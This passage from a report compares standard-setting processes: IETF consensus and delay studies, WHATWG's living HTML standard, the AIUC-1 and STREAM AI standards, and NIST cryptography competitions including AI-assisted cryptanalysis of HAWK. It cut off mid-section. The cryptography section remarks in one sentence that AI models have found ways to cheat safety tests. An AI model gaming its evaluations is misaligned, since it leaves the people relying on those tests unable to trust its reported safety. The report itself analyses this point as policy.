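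In the IETF, which has no members and holds no votes, a group's chair decides whether there is "rough consensus". Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that this depends on how the group has dealt with objections, not on how many people agree. The chair may ask people in a meeting to hum for or against a proposal, but only to get a sense of the room. Suppose an engineer objects that a proposal is needlessly complicated. The group may accept that she is right but keep the proposal because it resembles code that already works. The chair can then declare rough consensus over her objection, as long as the group has properly considered it and given her its reasons.

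Resnick also warns chairs against false agreement. An objector may give up from exhaustion, or two people may each drop a valid objection to the other's proposal. Either way, the standard keeps faults that nobody has addressed.

*The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft consolidating the IETF's rules, describes the remaining steps. (The charter of the group revising the rules, *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*, allows only narrow updates.) The IESG reviews each document and announces a "last call", during which anyone can comment. For a new standard, the last call lasts at least two weeks, or four if no working group proposed the standard.

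Anyone who thinks the group made a technical mistake can appeal to the chair, then to the area director who supervises the group, then to the IESG, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). The Spanish engineer in the earlier example could therefore pursue her objection herself. An appeal must begin within two months and state the decision being appealed, the grounds and the remedy sought, according to IAB (2026). The rules deliberately set no deadline for deciding the appeal.

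### Document types and maturity levels

The IETF publishes finished documents as Requests for Comments (RFCs). A published RFC never changes, as *HTTP Cookies* notes, so any update needs a new document.

| Label | Purpose | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental or Informational | Share ideas or information without endorsing them as a standard | IETF consensus to publish and IESG review |
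| Best Current Practice | Recommend how to run networks or the IETF itself | The same review as a Proposed Standard |
| Proposed Standard | Offer a stable specification that people can use | IETF consensus and no known technical omissions, with rare exceptions |
| Internet Standard | Mark a specification as mature | Six months as a Proposed Standard, two independent implementations that work together, and widespread use |
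| Historic | Mark a specification as obsolete | IESG decision |

The IETF usually doesn't require running code for a Proposed Standard, despite its motto of "rough consensus and running code". It requires two implementations at a later stage. This is a strong check on the text, because if two teams write software from the same document and their programs can't communicate, the document may be ambiguous or wrong.

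The six-month wait would be awkward for an AI test because it is longer than the shorter model generation used earlier in this report. A new version of an Internet Standard must also repeat the whole process.

### How commercial interests slowed agreement

The private sector's share of IETF participants rose from about 50% in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010), which the *American Economic Review* published in 2012, Simcoe investigated whether this shift slowed the IETF's work.

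Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003, and analysed the 2,601 that were revised at least once. Drafts that became Proposed Standards took an average of 774 days to go from the first version to the last.

He measured commercial interest by what he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of email domains on a group's mailing list that belonged to companies in the year before a draft appeared. He identified companies mainly by their .com and .net addresses. A high percentage suggests that the group's work affects real products, so companies have more to win or lose.

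Commercial groups might also be slow because they work on harder technology. Simcoe therefore compared standards with Experimental and Informational documents, often from the same groups. These go through the same publication process, but companies have little reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow. In simplified form, his equation was:

*T* = α*I* + β*D* + τ*DI* + other factors

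*T* is the number of days, *D* is the commercial percentage, and *I* is 1 for a standard and 0 for other documents. β measures how delays change with commercial participation for all documents, and τ measures the additional change for standards.

Simcoe estimated τ at 7.8 days per percentage point of commercial participation, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 11.5 days. A 30-point rise in commercial participation would add almost eight months. The estimate fell to 6.8 days when he matched similar documents and 5.4 when he compared documents within the same working group. Authors sometimes turn a contested standard into an Informational document, so he also used requirement words such as "must" in the first draft to predict whether they originally wanted a standard. This raised the estimate to 12.3 days.

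But the eight-month figure depends on the comparison group. In the main estimate, each extra point was associated with standards taking about 4.5 days longer and other documents taking 3.3 days less. Simcoe counts the whole difference as delay because he assumes standards would also have become faster without the conflict. If they wouldn't have, the added delay is closer to four and a half months.

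Conflict also explains only part of the slowdown. Standards took 49 days longer each year, but the other documents also slowed, by 31 days a year, even though companies had little reason to fight over them.

The gap between standards and other documents was about five months larger for proposals with an author from a university or non-profit. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to offer in negotiations. This is firmer evidence that wide participation can slow agreement than the recollections of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees. But when proposals were compared within the same working group, the effect fell to three months and was no longer statistically significant.

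The IETF does not seem to have become faster since. The RFC Editor released a study of a 2018 sample in which the average RFC took 40 months. This is close to the 44 months that ISO needed for ISO/IEC 23894, even though the IETF holds no national votes. Working groups accounted for 34 of the 40 months, so shortening the last call would save very little time.

Late agreement can make a standard less useful. A history of internet routing, *ex uno pluria* (2017), gives the example of multicast, which sends one stream of data to many receivers. By the time engineers agreed on practical techniques, the internet's infrastructure had become hard to change, which hindered deployment. This is one case, and other obstacles may have contributed. An AI company could similarly build its testing around a poor method while a committee is still discussing a better one.

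### When holding out selects the better proposal

Delay can also have a benefit. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009; published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2012) models agreement as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up.

Two companies each propose a standard. Each knows the quality of its own proposal but not its rival's, and the two qualities are independent. The companies can't compromise or pay each other. Both would rather have either standard than none, and both lose value while they wait. If the winning proposal has quality *q*, its sponsor receives *Wq* and the loser receives *Lq*, where *W* is larger than *L*. Farrell and Simcoe measure the companies' vested interest by *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*. If *v* is 1, the winner receives twice as much as the loser.

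A company that gives up receives a share of its rival's quality, so its own quality makes no difference to that payoff. If it wins, its payoff depends on its own quality. A company with a better proposal therefore has more reason to hold out, and the sponsor of the worse proposal gives up first. If that proposal has quality *q*, the fraction of the standard's value left by then is:

δ(*q*) = [*K*(*q*)/μ]^*v*

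Here μ is the average quality of a proposal, and *K*(*q*) is the part of that average contributed by proposals of quality *q* or better.

#### A worked example

If every quality between 0 and 100 is equally likely, the formula becomes δ(*q*) = [1 − (*q*/100)²]^*v*. Suppose also that *v* is 1 and a year's delay reduces the standard's value by about 39%.

| Qualities of the two proposals | Time to agreement | Value of the winner after the delay | Average value of an immediate coin toss |
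|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 80 | 1 month | 76.8 | 50 |
| 80 and 90 | 2 years | 32.4 | 85 |

Waiting works well when one proposal is poor, because its sponsor soon gives up. When both are good, the companies spend two years finding a slightly better standard and lose most of its value to the delay.

The next table averages over all possible pairs. In the last column, a neutral participant who doesn't know which proposal is better lets the companies hold out for the best length of time, then chooses at random if neither has given up.

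| Winner's payoff compared with loser's | *v* | Wait until one gives up | Toss a coin immediately | Neutral participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 66.7 | 50 | 66.7 |
| 1.5 times | 0.5 | 58.9 | 50 | 60.2 |
| 2 times | 1 | 53.3 | 50 | 57.3 |
| 3 times | 2 | 45.7 | 50 | 54.6 |

With these numbers, waiting is better than an immediate coin toss if winning is worth less than about 2.4 times as much as losing. The averages don't depend on how quickly the standard loses value, because companies that lose more by waiting give up sooner.

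#### Doubts about the selection effect

People may hold out for reasons other than quality. Farrell and Simcoe note that small companies are often keener than large ones to have any standard, so a large company may win because it can wait longer. If both proposals are always equally good, the companies still delay, but the delay doesn't produce a better standard. Resnick's rules for chairs also conflict with the model, since a chair who follows them shouldn't count an exhausted objector as agreeing.

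Evidence for the effect is weak. Simcoe found in earlier versions of his study that slower standards received more citations, while slower documents of other kinds did not. But important standards may attract both more arguments and more citations, and the RFC Editor's study found only a loose connection between citations and use.

### Ways to shorten the wait

A neutral participant gives up some quality for speed. If *v* is 1 in the example, they step in when only proposals above 33 remain, and the average quality of the chosen standard falls from 66.7 to 61.7. If *v* is 2, they step in earlier and the average falls to 58.1. The shorter wait more than makes up for the lower quality. The role could go to a committee member with a deciding vote, a large customer, or a government agency that will choose if the companies miss a deadline.

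Another remedy is to reduce what the companies stand to win. For example, a standards body can require owners of essential patents to license them on reasonable terms. Lowering the stakes shortens the wait without worsening the selection between existing proposals, but it can lower quality by giving companies less reason to improve their proposals beforehand. When stakes are already high, however, a company may gain more from the shorter delay than it loses from the lower stakes, so its incentive to improve its proposal can increase.

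Companies also have less at stake when work on a standard starts before they have products to protect, but engineers then know less about what they will need. Farrell and Simcoe mention the internet's 32-bit addresses, whose designers didn't anticipate later demand.

A committee can also include both proposals as options, as one did to break a deadlock over computer modems. Two products can then follow the standard without being fully compatible. In an AI test, two laboratories could likewise choose different scoring rules and get results that nobody can compare.

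More frequent meetings probably help less, because the companies are waiting for each other to give up rather than for a chance to talk. The IEC reported in 1994 that it had cut approval and publication time by 60%, while drafting time had stayed about the same.

### Why safety standards are different

Companies often adopt compatibility standards without outside pressure because products that work together reach a wider market. Safety standards mostly limit harm to other people, so companies usually adopt them only under the outside pressure that Roberts and Ziosi described.

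This undermines the model's assumption that everyone prefers either proposal to no standard. Suppose a developer would have to spend $1 million a year on a lenient test or $10 million on a strict one. The developer saves money as long as there is no agreement, so it can hold out longer than a university researcher who has other work to do. Delay then favours whoever can wait longer, even if the researcher's test is much better.

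A deadline can make waiting costly, but not if it moves when the standards are late, as the EU's did.

Safety tests also lack the feedback that programmers get when two programs fail to connect. Two laboratories can run the same biology test, get the same score and both be wrong about whether the model would help a novice. Comparing their results is still worthwhile because it exposes unclear instructions, but it doesn't show that the test measures the right thing.

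Some faults in internet standards are hard to find by checking that two implementations connect. Cookies, the data that websites store in a browser, can work as intended and still let companies track people. According to *The Role of Institutions in the Design of Communication Technologies*, the IETF's standards process quickly recognised privacy and security flaws such as third-party cookies. Open review by people who look for harm to users is therefore more relevant to AI tests than a rule that two implementations must connect.

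Simcoe's finding that commercial conflict slows agreement probably applies to AI too, because the conflict arises when standards create winners and losers. The stakes may be higher if a test can delay a model's release. But the 7.8-day estimate comes from one organisation in one decade, so we can't use it to predict the delay for an AI standard. Simcoe expects similar conflicts over certification programmes and codes of conduct, but notes that they may lead to poor compliance or competing standards instead of delay. AI companies can already choose between several bodies, so a quick agreement may only mean that the people who disagreed went elsewhere.

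The case for a neutral participant is stronger in AI than in the model, where the participant can only guess which proposal is better. A government institute could run both proposed tests on the same models and compare the results with trials involving real people. In the example, choosing the better proposal immediately would be worth 66.7 on average, while a neutral participant's guess is worth 57.3 when *v* is 1. The trials would also take time, but they would produce evidence about the tests, whereas a war of attrition between AI companies might only show which company was more patient.

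## HTML as a continuously edited standard

The standard for HTML, the language of web pages, changes about three times a week, whereas an RFC never changes after publication. Its publisher, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG), calls HTML a "living standard" because it has no final edition. Anyone can propose a change in public, and an editor decides whether to make it.

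### Why there were two versions of HTML

In the early 2000s the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a membership organisation, was in charge of HTML but wanted to move the web to a stricter relative called XHTML. People from three browser makers, Apple, the Mozilla Foundation and Opera Software, founded WHATWG in 2004. According to WHATWG's *FAQ*, the three were worried about W3C's plans for XHTML and thought it was neglecting HTML and the needs of web developers.

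HTML had not kept up as web pages turned into applications. In its *WHAT open mailing list announcement* (2004), WHATWG complained that these applications often relied on browser behaviour that nobody had documented properly. *The Case for HTML First Web Development* (2026) describes how proprietary products filled the gap for multimedia.

WHATWG first planned to publish snapshots of its drafts and submit them to a standards organisation. It later dropped the snapshots, and *HTML is the new HTML5* explained that WHATWG had in effect been working without them for years. W3C kept publishing numbered editions, so two different texts were presented as the standard. Daniel Glazman, a small-scale software developer, complained that W3C had removed the hgroup element while WHATWG had kept it. His team had to choose which text to follow and might have to remove the element from its product.

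W3C came to see the two competing HTML texts as "generally harmful for the community". Under its agreement with WHATWG (W3C, 2019), WHATWG edits the only current text, and W3C dropped its plans for HTML 5.3. W3C can endorse WHATWG's six-monthly snapshots as "Recommendations", its name for finished standards. In an endorsed snapshot, any feature without two working implementations is for information only.

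If W3C objects to something, the dispute can go to WHATWG's Steering Group and then to W3C's director. W3C can refuse to endorse the snapshot or, as a last resort, publish its own version, in which case WHATWG can end the agreement. But W3C can't stop a change to the living text. It has since endorsed snapshots of HTML, as van Kesteren reported in *Update from the Steering Group*, and now sends readers to WHATWG's text as the current standard.

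### One change, from public issue to browser

A 2025 security fix shows how the process works. An HTML attribute is a value attached to part of a page, and it can contain angle brackets (`<` and `>`). When a program used a browser to write out part of a page as HTML, the browser used to copy the brackets unchanged. If the program then put that HTML back into a page, the browser could treat the value as a new tag, which attackers could exploit to run their own code. The fix makes browsers write the brackets as `&lt;` and `&gt;` instead.

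Safari's engine, WebKit, once escaped the brackets in this way. *Fix serialization of HTML Element attributes* (Dumez, 2016) proposed stopping because the standard didn't call for it and Firefox and Chrome followed the standard. Making the browsers agree removed a useful protection, which wasn't restored for almost nine years.

#### What a change needs

The Working Mode, WHATWG's guide to its daily work, requires support from implementers, in practice mainly browser makers, and a new feature needs the support of at least two. A change should come with automated tests, and somebody must file a bug report for each browser that fails them. WHATWG has a checklist with separate lines for the engines behind Chrome, Firefox and Safari.

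The shared test for this fix, Web Platform Tests' *Escape "&lt;" and "&gt;" in attribute values when serializing*, is only a few lines long. It puts angle brackets in an attribute and checks the result of two ways of serializing it.

#### Objections and the editor's decision

The main objection, raised in Borncity's *Will all browsers and the web 'soon' be broken?*, was that existing websites might depend on the old behaviour. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, looked for problems by turning the fix on for a small share of users and gradually raising that share to 10% of those on the ordinary version. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2025) reports a single complaint, about a software test that checked the exact HTML Chromium produced.

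Alex Russell, one of the three people who approved the release, pointed out that the trial could have missed problems in companies' internal applications. Another engineer explained that companies tend not to run test versions of Chrome and often turn off its usage and crash reports. The absence of complaints was therefore weakest as evidence about companies, the users with the most old software. Russell asked for a longer trial and a switch to turn the fix off quickly.

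Mozilla and the WebKit developers supported the fix, but the standard's text had still not changed. When someone asked why, the fix's developer, Michał Bentkowski, pointed to a WHATWG reviewer's suggestion to wait until Chromium had released it. The editors accepted the change once all the browsers were preparing to ship it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 August 2024 | Chromium announces that developers can test the fix |
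| 9 May 2025 | Chromium's developers ask to release it to everyone |
| 13 May 2025 | Three Chromium reviewers approve |
| 20 May 2025 | WHATWG changes the standard |
| 24 June 2025 | Chrome 138 and Firefox 140 include the fix |
| About September 2025 | Planned release of Safari 26 with the fix |

The first date comes from Chromium's *Ready for Developer Testing* (2024) and the last three from *HTML spec change* (Bentkowski, 2025). Three days after the standard changed, the contributor domenic used the fix as an example in *Add a section on "Risky changes" to the working mode* (2025). He proposed that when only one browser is leading a risky change, the editors should wait until many users have tried it.

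### How fast the text and the browsers change

Chrome and Firefox users got the fix 300 days after Chromium announced testing. WHATWG's editors waited for the browsers and changed the text 265 days into that period, so the 35 days between the text change and the fix reaching users understate how long the process took. The 300 days exclude any earlier discussion of the issue.

In other cases the text changed first, and browsers took years to follow or never did. WHATWG's *Improving interoperability* (2017) says the group dealt with this by asking for tests and browser bug reports with each change. Contributors found that browser makers then responded much sooner, including when they disagreed.

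The text of the HTML standard changes often. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / whatwg / html issue stats* counts 168 accepted changes in a single year, or 3.2 a week. One issue of W3C's *Weekly github digest (HTML specs)* lists three changes, including one that only reworded some terms. Open Hub's *html-mirror* counts 12,484 edits by 453 people over the standard's history.

Proposals closed in that year took seven days on average, according to Ecosyste.ms, but new proposals will probably take longer on average. The figure leaves out proposals that are still open, which tend to be the difficult ones. The average for all the proposals in Ecosyste.ms's records is two months.

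Sender reports in *WPT an overview and history* (2024) that the shared test collection had more than 56,000 tests in December 2024, containing 1.8 million smaller checks. It covers the whole web platform, not just HTML. The project runs each test every couple of hours, so a browser maker can quickly see where its product differs from the standard.

Browsers don't always pass the existing tests. In early 2025, only 29% of the tests that browser makers and others had selected for a joint project passed in every browser. By the end of the year, 97% did, according to WebKit's *Interop 2025*. The group picked areas that needed work, so the 29% is a poor measure of compatibility across the web as a whole. But the improvement suggests that browser makers can adopt a standard quickly when they agree on what to fix first.

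### Snapshots, patents and appeals

WHATWG had no formal governance until 2017, when Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla set up the Steering Group. The *Steering Group Agreement* (2017) requires a new member to develop a major browser engine, distribute it widely and have the existing members' unanimous consent. The group can decide most other matters by a two-thirds vote, so three of the four companies can outvote the fourth.

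The founders also wanted clear rules on patents. Contributors promise everyone free use of any patents that cover their own contributions. Extending that promise to other people's contributions is harder when the text may change next week. The editors therefore publish a dated "Review Draft" about every six months, and participants have a fixed period to check it and exclude particular patents from that wider promise.

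By the formula used earlier, someone who relied only on these drafts would be using text about three months old on average. WHATWG wants developers to use the living text instead because it contains the latest corrections. WHATWG also keeps a permanent copy of the text after each edit.

If the Spanish engineer from the earlier example finds a mistake in HTML, she can report it directly. To appeal formally, she or her employer must already have signed the contributor agreement, which covers patents. She must also try to settle the matter with the editor before going to the Steering Group.

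WHATWG's *Workstream Policy* requires the editor to mark the disputed passage "Objection Pending" during the appeal and leave it out of the next Review Draft. This lets readers see the dispute without holding up the whole standard. But the Steering Group decides "in its sole discretion", and the person appealing can't take the matter further within WHATWG, whereas the IETF allows several levels of appeal.

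### What users and small companies lose

#### A moving target

A company might sign a contract to build a website that follows "the HTML Living Standard". At 168 changes a year, the standard would change about 84 times in the first six months. If the customer complained, the two sides could disagree about which version the company had promised to follow.

The contract could name one of the permanent copies. WHATWG keeps them so that people can record exactly what the text was on a given day, but it discourages other standards organisations from citing them because they contain mistakes that editors have since fixed. That advice is sensible for someone building a browser, but a judge deciding what a supplier owed its customer in March needs the March text, even if it contains mistakes.

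WHATWG can also reasonably argue that HTML is more stable than you would expect from the number of edits. Browser makers are reluctant to break old pages, so features rarely disappear. A more common difficulty is that editors add new features to an otherwise stable section. In a discussion of labels for stable sections, Chris Wilson of Google asked what would happen to the label if an editor added one new option to the video element.

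The pace of change is harder for small developers to manage. Glazman argued that only major companies with large teams could keep up with a living standard. Since the 2019 agreement, developers no longer have to choose between two texts, but a small team still has to follow about three changes a week.

#### Power for browser makers

One headline about the agreement was *Browser Vendors Win War With W3C* (2019). A reader of W3C's announcement complained that W3C had given in to a group that didn't respect it. WHATWG, however, says in *Further working mode changes* that its community is in control and that the Steering Group steps in only to resolve disputes.

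WHATWG has a better argument in its Working Mode, which tells editors not to "write fiction". Browser makers can ignore any text they dislike, so a rule that none of them will follow is useless to web developers. W3C's editions couldn't force browsers to change either. This explains why browser makers need to agree, but it doesn't show that they should also have the final say on other people's objections.

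The rule on implementer support would be a bad model for AI safety tests. If each new test needed the support of two AI developers, developers could block tests they expected to fail. Browser makers have less reason to do this, since they all gain when websites work in every browser.

#### Weaker standing for everyone else

A blind person who relies on a screen reader can report a problem or propose a feature without paying a fee. But a new feature needs support from two implementers, and her support doesn't count towards the two. The screen reader's developer can also file an issue, but can't join the Steering Group without building a browser engine.

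WHATWG responds that it judges proposals on their technical merit as well as their support, and that everyone outside the Steering Group takes part on the same terms. Since 2021, it has also tried to make participation easier by letting people who can't sign the contributor agreement ask for an invitation, according to W3C (2021).

In April 2025, WHATWG (2025) acknowledged that newcomers could struggle to attract attention or get a clear answer from browser makers, and introduced optional stages for larger proposals. The stages make a proposal's progress easier to see, but it still needs support from two browser makers to move forward. A user's best chance is therefore to persuade browser makers, perhaps with help from W3C, which promised to keep raising concerns such as accessibility.

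### AI documents that promise frequent revision

#### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that the company AIUC launched in mid-2025. The security company Mindgard claims in *AIUC-1 Explained* that certification involves testing agents in more than 5,000 hostile scenarios, and that the list changes every quarter. An update on 15 April 2026 revised or added 14 requirements and 23 controls, according to CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*. The update put more emphasis on approved interfaces, verified identities, logs and monitoring outside suppliers.

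A buyer can't tell from those totals who approved the changes or whether an agent certified in March would have passed in May. The buyer could look up the discussion, the tests and the earlier wording for an edit to HTML.

Sources also differ on who is behind AIUC-1. Resilient Cyber, whose author recently joined the consortium, credits the standard to a group that includes Salesforce, JP Morgan and Oracle. arc42's *AIUC-1* calls it a commercial initiative driven by a single small company. Both could be right if the members advise and the company decides, but a buyer would want to know which of them can reject a change.

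The compliance company Drata notes in *New Framework Support* (2026) that certification can be combined with AI insurance. This could be good for the standard, because an insurer that pays when a certified agent causes damage has a reason to keep the requirements strict. But the insurer has less reason to care about harm that its policies don't cover, and a company that earns money from certificates has a reason not to make them too hard to get.

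The schedule creates another problem. Resilient Cyber describes annual certification with outside testing every quarter. If a company was certified on 1 April 2026 and AIUC kept to quarterly updates, the standard would change four times before the certificate expired. The quarterly tests could cover some of the new requirements, but then the scores would be hard to compare.

Suppose an agent passed 95% of the scenarios in one quarter and 90% in the next. The agent may have become less safe, or the new scenarios may have been harder. The number of updated requirements doesn't help the tester tell which, but the tester could find out with a bridge test, by running both sets of scenarios on the same version of the agent.

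#### STREAM

McCaslin and colleagues promised less for STREAM, the reporting standard described at the start of this report. They published version 1 in August 2025 as a starting point and expected to update it as the science of evaluations matured. Version 1 was still current in October 2025, when *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared it with three developers' reports from that spring.

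McCaslin and colleagues invited researchers, practitioners and regulators to "use and iterate on" the standard, but that invitation does not include a rule for accepting changes. If a regulator and a group of researchers each produced their own version, developers would face the choice that Glazman faced with HTML. A named editor and a public list of accepted changes would prevent this without much extra work.

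Old results should be easier to compare under STREAM than under AIUC-1, because STREAM assesses written reports. The three reports in the October study predate STREAM, but the researchers could still check them against its 28 criteria. If a second version had 32 criteria, someone could score the same reports again. An AI agent may have changed or gone offline by the time a new set of tests is ready, so a tester who wants to compare the old and new tests has to run both while the agent is still available.

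## What years of public attack find in cryptography standards

Cryptographers invite people to break a design before they standardise it, because a mistake may not show up in use. Encrypted data looks the same whether or not an attacker can read it, whereas a mistake in the HTML standard often makes a page look wrong in one browser. Safety tests need similar treatment, since companies gain from passing them and models have found ways to cheat.

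### NIST's post-quantum competition

Websites and messaging apps rely on methods such as RSA, which a large enough quantum computer could break. In December 2016 NIST asked cryptographers around the world for replacements. It said it would judge them first on security, then on performance and the computing resources required, and then on practical matters such as how easily programmers could implement a scheme safely. Each team had to send a full specification, working code and an estimate of how much work the best known attack would take.

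NIST put the submissions online and ran a public mailing list for attacks and replies. Anyone could try to break a scheme, and rival teams had an obvious motive to do so. Teams could adjust their designs between rounds, and NIST published its reasons for keeping or dropping each scheme.

| Stage | Date | Schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions received | November 2017 | 82 |
| First round | December 2017 | 69 |
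| Second round | January 2019 | 26 |
| Third round | July 2020 | 15 (7 finalists and 8 alternates) |
| Selection | July 2022 | 4 chosen, 4 more sent to a fourth round |
| First standards | August 2024 | 3 published |
| End of fourth round | March 2025 | 1 more chosen |

Researchers broke one submission within hours of its publication, and teams withdrew five during the first round. The four winners in 2022 were CRYSTALS-Kyber, CRYSTALS-Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+, according to NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*. All but Falcon became standards in August 2024, with Kyber renamed ML-KEM and Dilithium renamed ML-DSA.

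The process took 92 months from the call to the first standards, about twice as long as ISO/IEC 23894 took. For 55 of those months, from the start of the first round to the selection, the main work was attacking the candidates.

### The breaks of Rainbow and SIKE

Two candidates survived most of that period and then fell within six months of each other.

| | Rainbow | SIKE |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Signing messages | Agreeing on a secret key |
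| Underlying design published | 2005 | 2011 |
| Date of the break | February 2022 | July 2022 |
| Time in the competition | 50 months | 55 months |
| Stage reached | Finalist | Fourth round |
| Computing time, lowest security level | 53 hours on a laptop | 62 minutes on one processor core, later about 10 |

Rainbow relied on the difficulty of solving many quadratic equations at once. Its designers stacked two layers of an older scheme, Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV), to improve efficiency. The second layer gave attackers extra structure to exploit. In the new attack, the attacker makes a random guess that is right about one time in 16. After a right guess, linear equations eliminate most of the unknowns, and a laptop can solve for the rest.

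Beullens reports in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* that the 53 hours are an average for the version of Rainbow submitted to the second round. The Rainbow team had enlarged the scheme slightly by the third round, but the attack beat all earlier ones on every version. UOV itself survived and is a candidate in a later NIST competition.

SIKE used secret paths between elliptic curves. Each person also had to publish where their path sent certain points, so that two people could arrive at the same key. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) lists earlier attacks that worked only on unusual settings or on people who reused their keys. The paper's new attack recovered the secret path in SIKE itself from the published points.

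The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC* reported that the Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE relied on a theorem Ernst Kani had proved in 1997. The theorem was 14 years older than SIKE's underlying design, but nobody had publicly connected the two. Sutherland's *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (2022) gives a running time of about 20 hours for the highest security level. SIKE's team accepted that the scheme was insecure and told people not to use it.

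Both schemes worked correctly for honest users, so ordinary software testing would not have revealed either flaw. The hurried Office Open XML ballot left an average of two minutes to discuss each response, and reviewers would have been very unlikely to come across Kani's theorem in that time.

### What an earlier finish would have approved

In July 2020, 15 schemes entered the third round of NIST's selection process. A year later, Rainbow was still one of three finalists for signatures, and SIKE was still an alternate. By August 2022, attackers had broken or seriously weakened both, along with GeMSS, another of the 15 and also a signature scheme. If NIST had approved all 15 in July 2020, it would have had to abandon a fifth of its standards within about two years.

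NIST would probably have been more selective. It had put SIKE among the alternates because it wanted more time to study them, and Rainbow's very large public keys made it suitable only for special uses. All four eventual winners were also among the 15, so NIST could have picked them in 2020. In that case, the extra two years would have affected only how much confidence people could have in the standards.

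NIST couldn't have known in 2020 which schemes would fail. The harm from a wrong choice would also have been hard to undo, because anyone who had recorded messages protected only by SIKE could have read them once SIKE was broken.

### Why eight years did not fix Dual_EC_DRBG

Dual_EC_DRBG was a standard for generating the random numbers used in cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, designed it, and NIST published it in June 2006. It stayed in force for almost eight years.

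The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step it has a secret internal number *s*. It publishes most of the digits of *sQ* as its random output and uses *sP* to make the next secret number. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. That person can multiply the output by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The result reveals the next secret number and so all later output. The generator omits 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can quickly try the roughly 65,000 possibilities.

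Researchers had already shown in 2006 that the generator's output was slightly less random than it should be. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the possible back door at a major cryptography conference. The standard offered a way to generate replacement points, but products that needed federal certification had to use the published ones. NIST did not advise people to stop using the generator until September 2013, after press reports on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. It withdrew the generator in April 2014.

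The warning about the back door was public for about six years before NIST acted on it. Part of the reason was that Shumow and Ferguson could show that a secret *d* might exist, but not that anyone had it. By contrast, anyone could run the SIKE attack and watch it recover a key. NIST should have required the NSA to prove it had chosen the points innocently. Instead, the critics had to prove it hadn't, and extra time couldn't help them do that.

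NIST also relied too heavily on the NSA's expertise. In 2014 an outside panel recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and be ready to reject the NSA's advice. In 2016 NIST adopted a written process for its cryptography standards. It set out principles such as openness and balance, and provided for public comment on drafts and regular reviews of old standards. The post-quantum competition began the same year. NIST had already run open competitions successfully, including the one that produced the encryption standard AES.

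An evaluation standard could have the same weakness if only one participant knew how its secret test questions or thresholds were chosen. Years of public comment would do little good unless critics could make that participant explain those choices.

### What AI reviewers found in 2026

NIST began a second competition, for additional signature schemes, in 2022. It accepted 40 submissions, narrowed them to 14 in 2024, and narrowed those to nine in May 2026 after another 18 months of evaluation, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). The team behind HAWK, one of the nine, withdrew the scheme 76 days after it advanced.

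#### HAWK

HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when researchers at Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to look for an attack on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model found and checked one in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but they hadn't established whether an attacker could find one. The model found one. Two copies of it worked on the idea together. The first rejected it as infeasible, but the second made it work. Their human supervisor knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices.

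For a small version called HAWK-256, the attack cut the expected work from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break. Doubling the keys would have restored the intended security but made HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's team confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack.

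This is strong evidence that AI can speed up review, though the 60 hours don't include all the work behind the result. The model began with an extensive literature review, so it drew on years of published work by human experts. Some of those experts were also getting close. One group wrote on NIST's forum that it had presented a related shortcut earlier in 2026 and had been "outpaced by AI".

#### A false alarm

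AI can also help reviewers reject bad objections. On 25 June the same group had posted another possible attack on HAWK, which would have been far more damaging but depended on four assumptions the group had not tested. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes using commercial AI models to build and test much of the attack in 48 hours, with perhaps a few hundred prompts.

In a toy version of size 8, the attack succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials. At size 16, it failed in all 51. Those failures prove little on their own, because even at the earlier success rate, all 51 trials would fail 70% of the time. Saarinen's better evidence was that a number related to how many attempts the attack needs grew about 360-fold when the size doubled. The paper's claim implied that the attempts would grow only about eightfold. Saarinen traced the problem to the fourth assumption and published the objection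 ten days after the paper. The group later accepted that one of its assumptions was wrong.

#### The time needed to check results

Anthropic's other main result was an attack on a weakened form of AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best but still completely impractical. The model found it in a week, and two researchers who were not cryptography experts then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

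In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green calls verification the new bottleneck. The HAWK attack is easy to check because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. Nobody can run the AES attack, so people have to check the argument. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to check that the theorem states the right thing. Green adds that models are better at producing plausible results than real ones.

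A standards body that lets AI systems submit objections would therefore need a way to sort them. Asking for a runnable demonstration where possible would help, as long as the body didn't dismiss every objection that lacked one, since the warning about Dual_EC_DRBG also lacked one.

### How far effort can replace waiting

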